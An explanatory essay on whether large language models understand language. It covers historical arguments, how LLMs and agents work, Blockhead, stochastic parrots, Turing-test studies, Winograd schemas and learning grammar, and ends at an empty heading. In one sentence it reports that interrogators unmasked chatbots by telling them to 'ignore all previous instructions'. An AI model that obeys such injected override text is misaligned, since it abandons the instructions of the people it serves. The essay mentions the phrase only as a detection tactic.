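# Have large language models settled whether machines can understand language, and what follows for the supposed barriers to general AI?

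## The claim, the machines it concerns, and the barriers once named

Large language models (LLMs), which chatbots such as ChatGPT run on, are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text and, with further training, to answer questions, write programs and carry out tasks. GPT-3, the first LLM to become widely known, appeared in 2020, and within a few years its successors could converse on almost any subject. Philosophers had long argued that no machine would ever do this, or that one that did would still not understand language. LLMs have reopened that argument and a wider one about whether machines can have intelligence, agency or goals.

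One position in the dispute makes three assertions:

1. Machines have achieved language understanding.
2. This weakens the other arguments that machines cannot reach general intelligence, meaning broad and flexible ability comparable to a person's.
3. Agency, intelligence and goals are next.

Each of these claims could be true while the others are false. Someone might accept that an LLM understands English without taking that as a reason to expect it to acquire goals. Someone else might expect machines to have goals but deny that they will understand anything.

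Writers tend to defend or attack the assertions one at a time. Agüera y Arcas (2022), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, argued early on that LLMs understand, writing that statistics "do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* makes a similar case but leaves open whether the models experience understanding. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a middle position. It credits current models with substantial functional understanding within bounded domains but denies that they have the human, experiential kind. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that some AI researchers expect LLMs to equal or surpass human general intelligence within a few years. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject such forecasts. They hold that general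 intelligence in a machine is mathematically impossible and that rising test scores are no evidence to the contrary.

### Descartes and Turing

In the *Discourse on the Method* of 1637, René Descartes allowed that one could conceive of a machine that imitates human behaviour, including speech. But he found it inconceivable that a machine could rearrange its words into a sensible reply to "whatever is said in its presence", as even the most slow-witted person can. A device with a fixed stock of replies would not have refuted him, because he was denying machines the open-ended range of human conversation.

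Three centuries later the British mathematician Alan Turing made open-ended conversation the test. Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, set aside the question "Can machines think?", since settling it by the common use of the words would come down to an opinion poll, and put a game in its place. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Typing keeps voice and appearance out of it, which Turing wanted, because the game was to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification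 after five minutes. (LLMs now pass short, controlled versions of the test.)

Turing also listed things that people said a machine would never do, including using words properly, learning from experience, having initiative, doing something really new, and enjoying strawberries and cream. He observed that people seldom supported these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the clumsy, single-purpose machines they had seen.

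### How a language model works

A neural network consists of layers of simple units with weighted connections between them. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes a result to the next layer. Training changes the weights in small steps, over millions or billions of examples, to reduce a measure of error. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. Turing wanted to admit machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they operate because they had used "a method which is largely experimental".

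An LLM takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The fragments need not mean anything by themselves. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns them into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026).

From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next:

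P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

In an example from Silver (2026, *Beyond Popular Science*), a model given the words "The capital of France is" assigns a probability of 0.85 to "Paris" and 0.03 to "located", which leaves 0.12 for the rest of the vocabulary. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually comes next in the text. If that word is "Paris", the penalty is −ln 0.85, or about 0.16. If it is "located", the penalty is −ln 0.03, or about 3.5, and training adjusts the weights to make "located" somewhat more likely in similar contexts. To generate text, software picks a token (the most probable one, or a random draw according to the probabilities), adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text.

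The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. At every layer, a mechanism called attention updates that vector with information from other tokens, giving the most weight to those most relevant in context. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text.

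In pretraining, developers train the network only to predict the next token in text and code from across the internet, often trillions of words. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not much use for anything else. Silver notes that such a model, when asked "What is your first name?", may reply "What is your last name?", since the two questions often follow each other on forms and in dialogues. In post-training, developers make the model usable by training it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on human raters' judgements of which outputs they prefer. The most capable models are also trained to write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Many models now also handle images and sound by turning them into tokens.

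People often infer from all this that an LLM only predicts the next word and so cannot reason or understand, an inference Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. People who reason this way overlook post-training, which optimises the network for things other than prediction, and they mistake the training objective for a full description of what the system does. Millière and Buckner have a point, but showing that the objective doesn't rule out an ability is no evidence that the system has it.

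A model by itself can only output tokens. To turn it into an agent, engineers wrap it in an ordinary computer program called a harness. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) summarize this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a faulty program. The harness sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a command to run the program's tests, and the harness runs them and adds the error message to the text. The model processes the longer text and proposes a change to one file. The harness makes the change and reruns the tests, and the cycle repeats until they pass or the attempt reaches some limit. The network's weights usually stay the same throughout, and anything the agent retains between steps is in the text and files that the harness keeps. The answer to whether "the model"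 remembers or wants something may therefore differ between the network and the whole loop.

### The barriers

Seven obstacles recur in the arguments against machine intelligence.

- Meaning: the philosopher John Searle argued in 1980, in the thought experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts, that computers handle symbols by their form alone and that no program can get from form to meaning.
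- Common sense: Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, held from 1965 onwards that formal rules cannot capture the unspoken background on which human understanding depends.
- Combining words systematically: anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry", and Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a neural network either lacks this ability or has it only by implementing a classical symbol-processing system.
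- A body: some theorists think that words get their meaning through physical contact with the things they stand for.
- Lasting learning: people go on learning from whatever happens to them, whereas an LLM's weights ordinarily stay as training left them.
- Agency: a machine, on this objection, waits for someone to prompt it and never acts on its own initiative.
- Goals: whatever a machine pursues, its designers or users chose for it.

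Some of these are claims of a barrier in principle, one that no amount of scale or engineering could remove from a given kind of machine. Others may describe only a barrier in practice, something that current systems do badly and better methods might fix. Turing found the distinction in a remark by Douglas Hartree, a computing pioneer, about the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century but never completed. Ada Lovelace had written that the Engine could not originate anything. Hartree thought she was right about the machines of her day, but that it was a separate and exciting question whether a machine could in principle "think for itself".

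The supposed barriers apply to different kinds of machine. Dreyfus aimed at programs that follow explicit rules. Nobody writes such rules for an LLM, so his argument does not carry over to LLMs without further work. Even a mathematical proof of a limit can apply only narrowly. Some problems need many steps in sequence, and a transformer (the type of network behind nearly all LLMs) cannot solve them in a single pass from input to output, but it can solve a larger class of problems if it writes out intermediate steps and feeds them back in. Searle meant every digital computer, present or future, in so far as it merely runs a program. Landgrebe and Smith also mean every computer, whatever its speed or hardware. They argue that a computer can only execute a mathematical model, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being in a changing environment. Lasting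 learning looks more like a barrier in practice, since nothing about a neural network prevents further changes to its weights while it is in use.

A machine's success counts more against some of these than others. Descartes said a machine could not do a certain thing, so a machine that does it refutes him. Searle assumed from the start that his imaginary computer would answer perfectly, so no test score can refute his argument.

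Test scores are also hard to interpret. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability the test is supposed to reveal. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block showed how much the two could differ by imagining a machine that holds an intelligent conversation purely by looking up replies in a store of all possible exchanges. LLMs do not work this way, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and their capacity to memorise is limited. But they do memorise some of that data, and they can exploit superficial patterns that happen to go with the right answers. A system can also have the ability and still fail the test because something unrelated gets in the way.

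SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, had faults that could both raise and lower models' scores. It consists of real problems from open-source software projects, and a model succeeds if its repair passes the project's own tests. The best systems were scoring near 80 per cent when, in February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on it. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and 59.4 per cent of them had serious flaws, including tests that rejected working solutions. The audit also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith cite the episode to argue against the idea that benchmarks demonstrate general ability. The memorised solutions support their argument, but the faulty tests count against it because they marked models down for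 correct work.

Millière and Buckner recommend testing models on new items under controlled conditions and running experiments on the network's internal workings to find out what produces its answers. Unsolved problems offer a third check, because an answer that nobody has found cannot be in the training data.

In 2025 LLMs reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The strongest models of late 2026 have solved research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. They also work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

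## What "understanding language" can mean

In a 2022 survey, 480 active researchers in natural language processing answered whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense". Of these, 51 per cent said yes and 49 per cent said no. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) used the result in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* to show how evenly the field had split. One side pointed to what models such as GPT-3 could do, which by then included doing well on tests named for language understanding. The other side replied that predicting words had taught the models the form of language but not its meaning. They argued that people know what a tickle is because they have bodies, whereas an LLM can only connect the word to other words.

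Mitchell and Krakauer thought that human understanding rests on concepts, or compact mental models of cause and effect, and that the LLMs of the time lacked them. But they left three questions open. Is it a category mistake to say that a system that only associates words with words can understand? Might the models form something like human concepts even without physical experience? And if they don't, could an enormous store of correlations still do everything that understanding does? Someone could answer yes to any of these and no to the others, because "understanding" means something different in each.

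### Four senses and a joke

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to explain the joke "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest." The chatbot answers that "interest" can mean the money a bank pays on savings or enthusiasm, and that the sentence plays on both. Does it understand the joke?

Functional understanding is the ability to use and respond to language correctly across a wide range of new cases. One good explanation of the joke is weak evidence of this ability, because the joke is old and explanations of it are online. A tester could change the ending to "but I lost my enthusiasm" and ask again. A system that has only learned to find double meanings in sentences like this will invent one, while a system with functional understanding will point out that the pun is gone. Establishing the ability takes many such tests, on both new and altered jokes. GPT-4 scored above human level on tests of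 irony and other non-literal language, but Keller and Eisenmann note that the test items came from earlier studies and were probably in its training data.

Mitchell and Krakauer describe a case in which a test score was badly misleading. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of whether a statement fits an argument. In one item, the argument was that a person who stole a car at 17 should still be able to vote, and BERT had to choose whether "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony" fit it. Researchers then found that words such as "not" were clues to the right answers. When they altered the items to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

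Semantic understanding is having words and internal states that are about things, and so can be true or false of them. If the chatbot outputs "banks pay interest", has it made a true statement about banks, or only produced a string of characters that a reader can take as one? No test score settles this, because philosophers disagree about what makes a word refer. On one theory, a word's history determines what it refers to. People today can refer to Napoleon because they belong to a community of speakers that reaches back to him, and an LLM may similarly inherit the reference of "bank" from people who wrote about banks they had dealt with. On other theories, reference requires perception and action, or an intention to communicate. The relevant evidence is therefore about how the system got its words and what it is connected to, and which of these facts matter depends on the theory.

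Model-based understanding is having an internal model of how things relate to each other and using it to answer new questions. For the joke, this would mean that the network represents both meanings of "interest" and uses both to produce its explanation. Researchers could look for the two representations, suppress the one for money, and see whether the explanation stops covering the financial meaning. They need to suppress it because a network may contain a representation without using it, just as a person's brain may encode Newton's law of gravitation while the person keeps misapplying it. What-if questions, such as whether the joke would still work if the speaker had been a baker, give indirect evidence.

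Conscious understanding includes an experience of grasping the meaning. People who get the joke usually notice the moment they see the second meaning, whether or not they find it funny. Researchers have no generally accepted theory of such experiences or way to measure them. The chatbot's report that it gets the joke is weak evidence of such an experience, because it learned from text in which people often say such things.

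So a careful judge might say that the chatbot has functional understanding of the joke, but wait for an experiment before deciding whether it has model-based understanding. The judge might also say that whether it has semantic understanding depends on a theory of reference, and admit to having no idea whether it has conscious understanding.

These four senses roughly match the scheme that Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) propose in *Machine understanding*, a review of the philosophy and psychology of understanding. They distinguish accounts based on abilities from those based on internal models. Either kind of account may also require that the ability or model has the right causal history, or that experience comes with it. They also recommend replacing "Do LLMs understand language?" with "Does S understand T?", where the speaker has to specify S and T. S might be a type of network, one trained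 model, that model with a search engine attached, or the model and its user together. T might be English syntax, the meanings of words, or one joke.

Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether a system understands anxiety. One has decoded its internal representations, another has its test results, another knows its training history, and the last has a theory of what it experiences. They could accept all of one another's findings and still disagree, because each means something different by "understanding". Some of the disagreement behind the survey's 51–49 split may have been of this kind.

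### Blockhead

*How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* (Trott, 2022) uses the name "duck test" for the common approach of assuming that a system that behaves as if it understands probably does. Some people go further and hold that understanding or intelligence is just behaving in the right way. The standard objection to this view is Ned Block's talking machine, now usually called Blockhead.

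*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block 1981) describes a machine that always has a sensible reply in an hour-long typed conversation, yet has, Block says, "the intelligence of a toaster". The number of strings of sentences that people could type in an hour is vast but finite. A team of programmers selects every string that reads as a conversation in which one party replies sensibly, perhaps by working out what a particular person, such as Block's aunt, would say, and stores them all. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types out the fourth sentence from one of them.

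If Blockhead explains the banker joke, it is repeating an explanation written by a programmer who understood the joke. Block compares Blockhead to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant because of the grandmasters' skill, not the man's. Blockhead thus has functional understanding, at least for an hour, without any model of what it is talking about.

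Block claimed only that some ways of producing behaviour rule out intelligence, not that a machine must work like a brain. He thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call Martians unintelligent because their minds processed information differently from ours. He thought his machine lacked a certain "richness" of processing, but admitted that he could not say much about what that was.

Some philosophers reject even this. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, holds that a system's thoughts depend only on how its outputs vary with its inputs. On his view, a body controlled by a huge set of spreadsheets would think just as its owner did if the spreadsheets reproduced the input-output pattern of the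 owner's brain. He acknowledges that the dominant view is against him.

Chen and colleagues give a smaller example that helps show how much Blockhead proves. A program called LOOK-UP stores measurements of how far an object fell in various times. Another, called EQUATION, calculates the distance from d = ½gt². On one test LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION only 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. But for a time that isn't in the table, such as 2.37 seconds, LOOK-UP gives no answer, while EQUATION gives about 27.5 metres.

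New questions will expose any ordinary table in this way. Blockhead is an exception only because Block stipulated that its table is complete, and nobody could build such a table. Even if the interrogator had only ten possible remarks at each turn, a conversation of a hundred turns could go 10¹⁰⁰ ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Blockhead is a good reason to deny that understanding consists in behaviour, but it gives us little reason to distrust behaviour as evidence of understanding, since no machine that anyone could build would handle a wide range of new cases by looking up the answers.

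LLMs have nowhere near enough memory to work like Blockhead. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters (mostly the connection weights). They gave some of the models random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, so the models could retain them only by memorising them. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter, so the figure depends on the set-up, but capacity again grew roughly in proportion to the size of the model. If that holds for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, it could memorise between 17 and 79 gigabytes, while a trillion words of English take up several thousand gigabytes. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real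 text, the models memorised until their capacity was full, then memorised less as they began to generalise.

A sceptic can accept that an LLM is not a lookup table and still suspect that it does something similar. Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated position, that LLMs interpolate between memorised examples and so succeed only on problems that resemble their training data. As evidence, sceptics cite cases where performance collapses after a superficial change in a task's wording. This is a claim about how far functional understanding extends, and researchers can test it one kind of problem at a time.

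### "It only predicts the next word"

People who have never heard of Blockhead often give a quicker argument against LLMs:

1. Developers train an LLM to predict the next token.
2. So predicting the next token is all that the finished LLM does.
3. Predicting the next token takes only statistics about which tokens tend to follow which, and no understanding.
4. So an LLM does not understand language.

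This argument is a step-by-step version of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Its first premise leaves out post-training. After post-training, a chatbot's probabilities no longer estimate how internet text would continue, and "predict" only loosely describes choosing what to output.

The step to 2 fails even for a model that has only been pretrained, because a training objective doesn't fully describe what the trained network does. Keller and Eisenmann compare this to evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that also defend territories and form social bonds.

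Prediction can involve more than Premise 3 allows. The correct continuation of "4817 × 263 =" is 1266871. There are far too many such problems for a network to have seen them all, so to the extent that it gets unseen ones right, it must be doing something that amounts to multiplication. Similarly, to predict a good explanation of a new pun, a network needs some way to keep track of both meanings.

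We can't infer whether an LLM understands language from the fact that it produces text one token at a time, just as we can't infer what a person understands from the fact that they type one character at a time.

Changing premise 3 can repair the argument. One replacement is that text contains only the form of language, so learning to predict text could never give a system access to meaning. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued for this in 2020 with a story about an eavesdropping octopus. Another is that nothing understands unless it has experiences. These versions are more serious, but they are about semantic and conscious understanding, and they hardly depend on the fact that LLMs learn by predicting the next word.

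### Stochastic parrots

Critics of LLMs got their best-known phrase, "stochastic parrot", from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper is mainly about the risks of ever larger language models, such as biased and undocumented training data, and readers who mistake fluent text for something a person meant. It calls a language model a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance) because it describes the model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how probably they combine, "without any reference to meaning".

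They based their case partly on experiments and partly on how language models are trained. On some tests of language understanding, models had relied on accidental clues, as BERT did with "not". They also argued that a language model has no intention to communicate and no model of the world or of its reader, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. People find meaning in its output because they are used to finding it in language. The experiments covered models from 2020 and earlier, and newer models could do better, but the argument about training, if sound, applies to any model that learns from text alone.

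In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender (2026) recalls that the stochastic parrots paper dates from the autumn of 2020, when people mostly weren't using language models to generate text. She says the phrase later "outran the paper". She also says she has never called AI a stochastic parrot, because she rejects "AI" as a description of any technology.

By 2026, "understanding language" stood for many different complaints. David Manheim distinguished seven that year and argued that some could be valid even if others were not.

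| What people mean by the phrase | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM is a table of how often tokens follow one another | Refuted | It computes with learned internal representations and handles sequences that never occurred in its training data |
| It does not reason, whatever its output looks like | Open | The answer depends on which internal process counts as reasoning, and researchers can look for that process |
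| Its skill is a brittle by-product of training and will collapse on unfamiliar problems | Open, but weakening | Models now solve many problems that are new to them |
| It cannot revise its beliefs, because its weights are fixed | Refuted | It can use new information in its context, and methods exist for updating weights during use |
| It cannot really take part in language, because nobody can hold it to account | No evidence about its abilities could refute it | The claim is about social standing |
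| It has no goals | Depends on what counts as a goal | Some versions are testable and others are not |
| It lacks consciousness, a soul or some other ingredient that computation cannot supply | No evidence about its abilities could refute it | The claim makes no prediction about what an LLM can do |

Both "refuted" verdicts need some qualification. Bender, Gebru and colleagues never held the frequency-table view, since they contrasted the new models with older ones that predicted each word from the previous five or so. On beliefs, the only claim that has failed is that a model with fixed weights cannot take in anything new. The list also omits an objection central to the 2021 paper, that words need a connection to something outside the text.

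Manheim mainly objects that the shared phrase hides these differences. Critics who disagree about what LLMs can do and what should happen next can all say "stochastic parrot" and seem to agree. When evidence refutes one version of the claim, they can move to another without noticing.

Trott uses the term "axiomatic rejection" for the view that LLMs cannot understand language by definition, which no evidence could refute. He points out that anyone who adopts this view must conclude that any comprehension test an LLM passes is a bad test, and that may include tests that psychologists and teachers rely on for people.

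Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper (she is not the Mitchell of Mitchell and Krakauer), defended the phrase in a 2026 blog post called *No, AI is not a Stochastic Parrot*. She applies it only to the language models inside AI systems, not to the whole systems. She says that these models parrot smaller spans of text, according to how probable they are as continuations, rather than whole passages. The phrase was meant to name a logical error in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that a fluent machine is intelligent. She also warns that people developed words like "thought" and "understanding" to describe other kinds of things.

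Mitchell is right that fluency can mislead. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist of 1966 did little more than spot key words such as "father" and return a stock reply, yet Block recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But the case for functional understanding in current LLMs now depends on proofs that pass checking and programs that run, rather than on fluency, and Mitchell's warning doesn't apply to those. Her description of how the models parrot is also less damaging than it sounds. The shorter the spans of text a model reuses, the harder it is to distinguish from a person, who also builds new sentences out of old words and phrases.

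## Tests of conversation, common sense and grammar

Turing's imitation game is the oldest test of functional understanding, and LLMs passed a demanding three-party version of it in 2025. They had already done well in an easier two-party version, where a judge talks to one partner and then decides whether it was a person. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a two-party game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. Players were right about their partners 68 per cent of the time, but only 60 per cent when the partner was a bot. A judge in the two-party version has nobody to compare the machine with, and may tend to call everyone human. In the three-party version, the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and knows that there is one of each. Judges in earlier three-party games picked out older LLMs more than 90 per cent of the time.

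### The three-party Turing test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) analysed 1,023 games played by 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from an online pool. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with two "witnesses", another participant and a machine, on a split screen that looked like a messaging app. Both witnesses tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose which one was human and gave a reason. Each participant played four games as interrogator and four as witness. Software delayed the machine's replies according to their length so that their speed would not reveal which witness was the machine.

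GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B each played with two different prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should pass for human, and added background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o played with the minimal prompt only. The last contestant was ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s. If interrogators could not spot even ELIZA, high scores for the LLMs would only mean that people were guessing.

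| Machine and prompt | Games in which interrogators chose it as the human | Undergraduates | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 21% | 17% | 25% |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would be judged human about 50 per cent of the time. With the persona prompt, LLaMa scored close to that and GPT-4.5 scored well above it, so interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they chose the actual person. With the minimal prompt, interrogators facing GPT-4.5 were right in 64 per cent of games, which still meets Turing's figure of no more than 70 per cent. *Who are you?* points out that Turing gave the 70 per cent figure as a forecast, not a pass mark.

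Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and extended the conversations from five minutes to fifteen. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected an LLM to fail in Finland because models see much less Finnish than English in training, and spoken Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. The researchers described the experiment to a model and asked it to propose a prompt, rather than writing a persona themselves. The prompt recommended incomplete sentences, forgotten details and no lists. ChatGPT 5.2 played 36 games with it, and judges were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. That is too few games to rule out a slight ability to tell the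 model from a human, and the model had some help, because software told it roughly how long the human's answer was. Still, the result weakens one criticism of the American experiment. Bergen had said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able "to figure out what it would take", which a model did in the Finnish experiment.

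Speech is harder to fake than typing. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people listening to spoken dialogues classified 73 per cent of them correctly.

#### What interrogators went by

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The most common reason they gave for a verdict was the witness's writing style, including details such as typos. A witness's ignorance was one of the better signs that it was human, because people often don't know things that an LLM does. The interrogators who did best typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this. Interrogators who knew more about LLMs or often used chatbots were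 no better at spotting them.

In 23 rounds, the Finnish judges cited colloquial language as a sign that the writer was human. They were right in two and wrong in 15. Usually the model had written the colloquial answer.

Critics say that a model can pass by using tricks of style. Jones and Bergen reply that such tricks alone cannot explain a pass, because to reach 50 per cent a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with, not just plausible. But if interrogators judge mostly by style, a machine can do this by having a more convincing style.

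The scores support the critics. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the network or whatever understanding of English it had. GPT-4o can discuss almost any subject and ELIZA mostly returns stock replies, yet GPT-4o did no better on the test. A low score is therefore weak evidence of how well a machine understands. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Bergen himself thinks that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

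Passing a conversation test is better evidence than failing one. A machine that talks to strangers for fifteen minutes on any topic, and is judged human more often than they are, can reply sensibly to a very wide range of remarks, which Descartes said no machine could do. ELIZA, which relies on stock replies, scored 17 per cent in the longer games, which shows that such replies would not have been enough.

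The result may also depend on whom the machine imitates. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier game among rock climbers, in which an LLM got the slang and facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

### Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he thought would be harder to fool than Turing's. It uses pairs of sentences like this one:

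- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. Most readers get this right without noticing that "it" could refer to either. Both sentences have the same grammar, so grammar alone can't show which object is meant. Readers seem to rely on knowing that a thing fits into a container only if it is smaller than the container.

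Levesque called such pairs Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example in 1972. The pairing blocks simple tricks. A program that always picks the nearest noun, for example, gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve by word association. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" was unsuitable because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Without these shortcuts, common sense seemed to be the only way to find the answer. The schemas therefore offered a way to check whether a machine had common sense, which Dreyfus had said formal rules could not capture.

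*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that at a competition in 2016 the best of six programs scored 58 per cent on a set of similar pronoun problems, and none did much better than chance. In 2018 systems built on BERT still did no better than guessing. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5 per cent on the standard set of 273 sentences. Another team reached 90.1 per cent that November, compared with about 95 per cent for people.

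The successful systems were language models that researchers pretrained on large amounts of text and then trained further on pronoun puzzles of the same type. Nobody gave them rules about trophies or containers. The team that reached 90.1 per cent collected about 44,000 new puzzles from online workers.

Ernest Davis, who had written most of the original schemas, and his co-authors concluded that the systems had beaten the test without acquiring common sense. The sentences were part of the problem, since other researchers found that 37 of the 273 could be solved by association after all. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house and "it" needs repairing, and people talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees. Scores dropped considerably when researchers corrected for such flaws, for lenient scoring and for material that might have been in the models' training text.

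But Kocijan and colleagues thought the deeper mistake was their own assumption that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to do so too. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis about this in 2011, predicting that the challenge would produce clever techniques for one narrow type of sentence "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Kocijan and colleagues had also decided not to make programs explain their answers, since there was no clear way to mark an explanation.

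This is a good argument that passing the test doesn't demonstrate common sense, but not that LLMs lack it. A system might learn how pronouns behave in a few hundred odd sentences without learning much about containers, or it might learn about containers and use that knowledge to interpret the pronouns. Both could get the same score. Kocijan and colleagues suggested looking at larger tasks instead, such as reading a long document and answering open questions about it, or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. They were pessimistic about language models in 2022, but LLMs now do both every day, and an agent that turns a written request into a working program often has to guess what the person meant but didn't say. The case that LLMs have a good deal of common sense, in the functional sense of understanding, rests much more on work like this than on Winograd schemas.

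### Can a network learn grammar from text?

Linguists had their own reason to doubt that a machine could learn language from examples. In 1957 Noam Chomsky compared the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but English speakers can tell that only the first is grammatical. Chomsky argued that a statistical model would treat both as equally remote from English, so whether a sentence is grammatical must be a separate question from how often its words occur together. Millière and Buckner report that this led to a view, held for decades, that only formal rules could describe what a speaker knows and that no learner could get such rules from data alone.

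The argument works against a model that only counts sequences of words, because the count for both strings would have been zero. It is less effective against a model that learns which words behave alike. "Colorless green ideas" has the same pattern as "tired old men", and a network that has learned the pattern can assign the phrase a higher probability than its reverse even if neither appeared in its training data.

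To find out whether LLMs pick up such patterns, researchers borrowed a method from psycholinguistics. They give a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". The two continuations form a minimal pair, because they differ in only one respect. Researchers include the singular noun "cabinet" because a model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will prefer "is", while a model that keeps track of the subject will prefer "are". They don't ask the model which is correct, since a model, like a person, might answer a grammar question correctly without following the rule in its own sentences, or follow the rule without being able to answer the question. Modern models do well on such tests across a wide range of constructions, including ones where the related words are far apart.

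They could still be using some cruder trick that happens to work. Two kinds of experiment make this unlikely.

1. Researchers control what the model learns from. In one study, they trained models only on text in which every verb stood right next to its subject. For those sentences, "agree with the nearest noun" and "agree with the subject" are equally good rules. The models nevertheless made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences that had many words in between.
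2. Researchers change the model's internal states while it runs. When they erased the information about whether the subject was singular or plural, the model got worse at choosing the verb. So the network was using that information to choose it, and did not just happen to contain it.

Other teams have identified the parts of a network that handle agreement and the parts that handle sentences such as "What did the cook burn?", where "what" is the object of "burn" but comes at the start of the sentence.

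Millière and Buckner conclude that statistical learners can become sensitive to the hierarchical structure of sentences. Chomsky's followers had said that nobody could learn syntax from data, but networks have learned a lot of it that way. This barrier in principle has therefore fallen, at least in its strong form.

#### Why this doesn't explain how children do it

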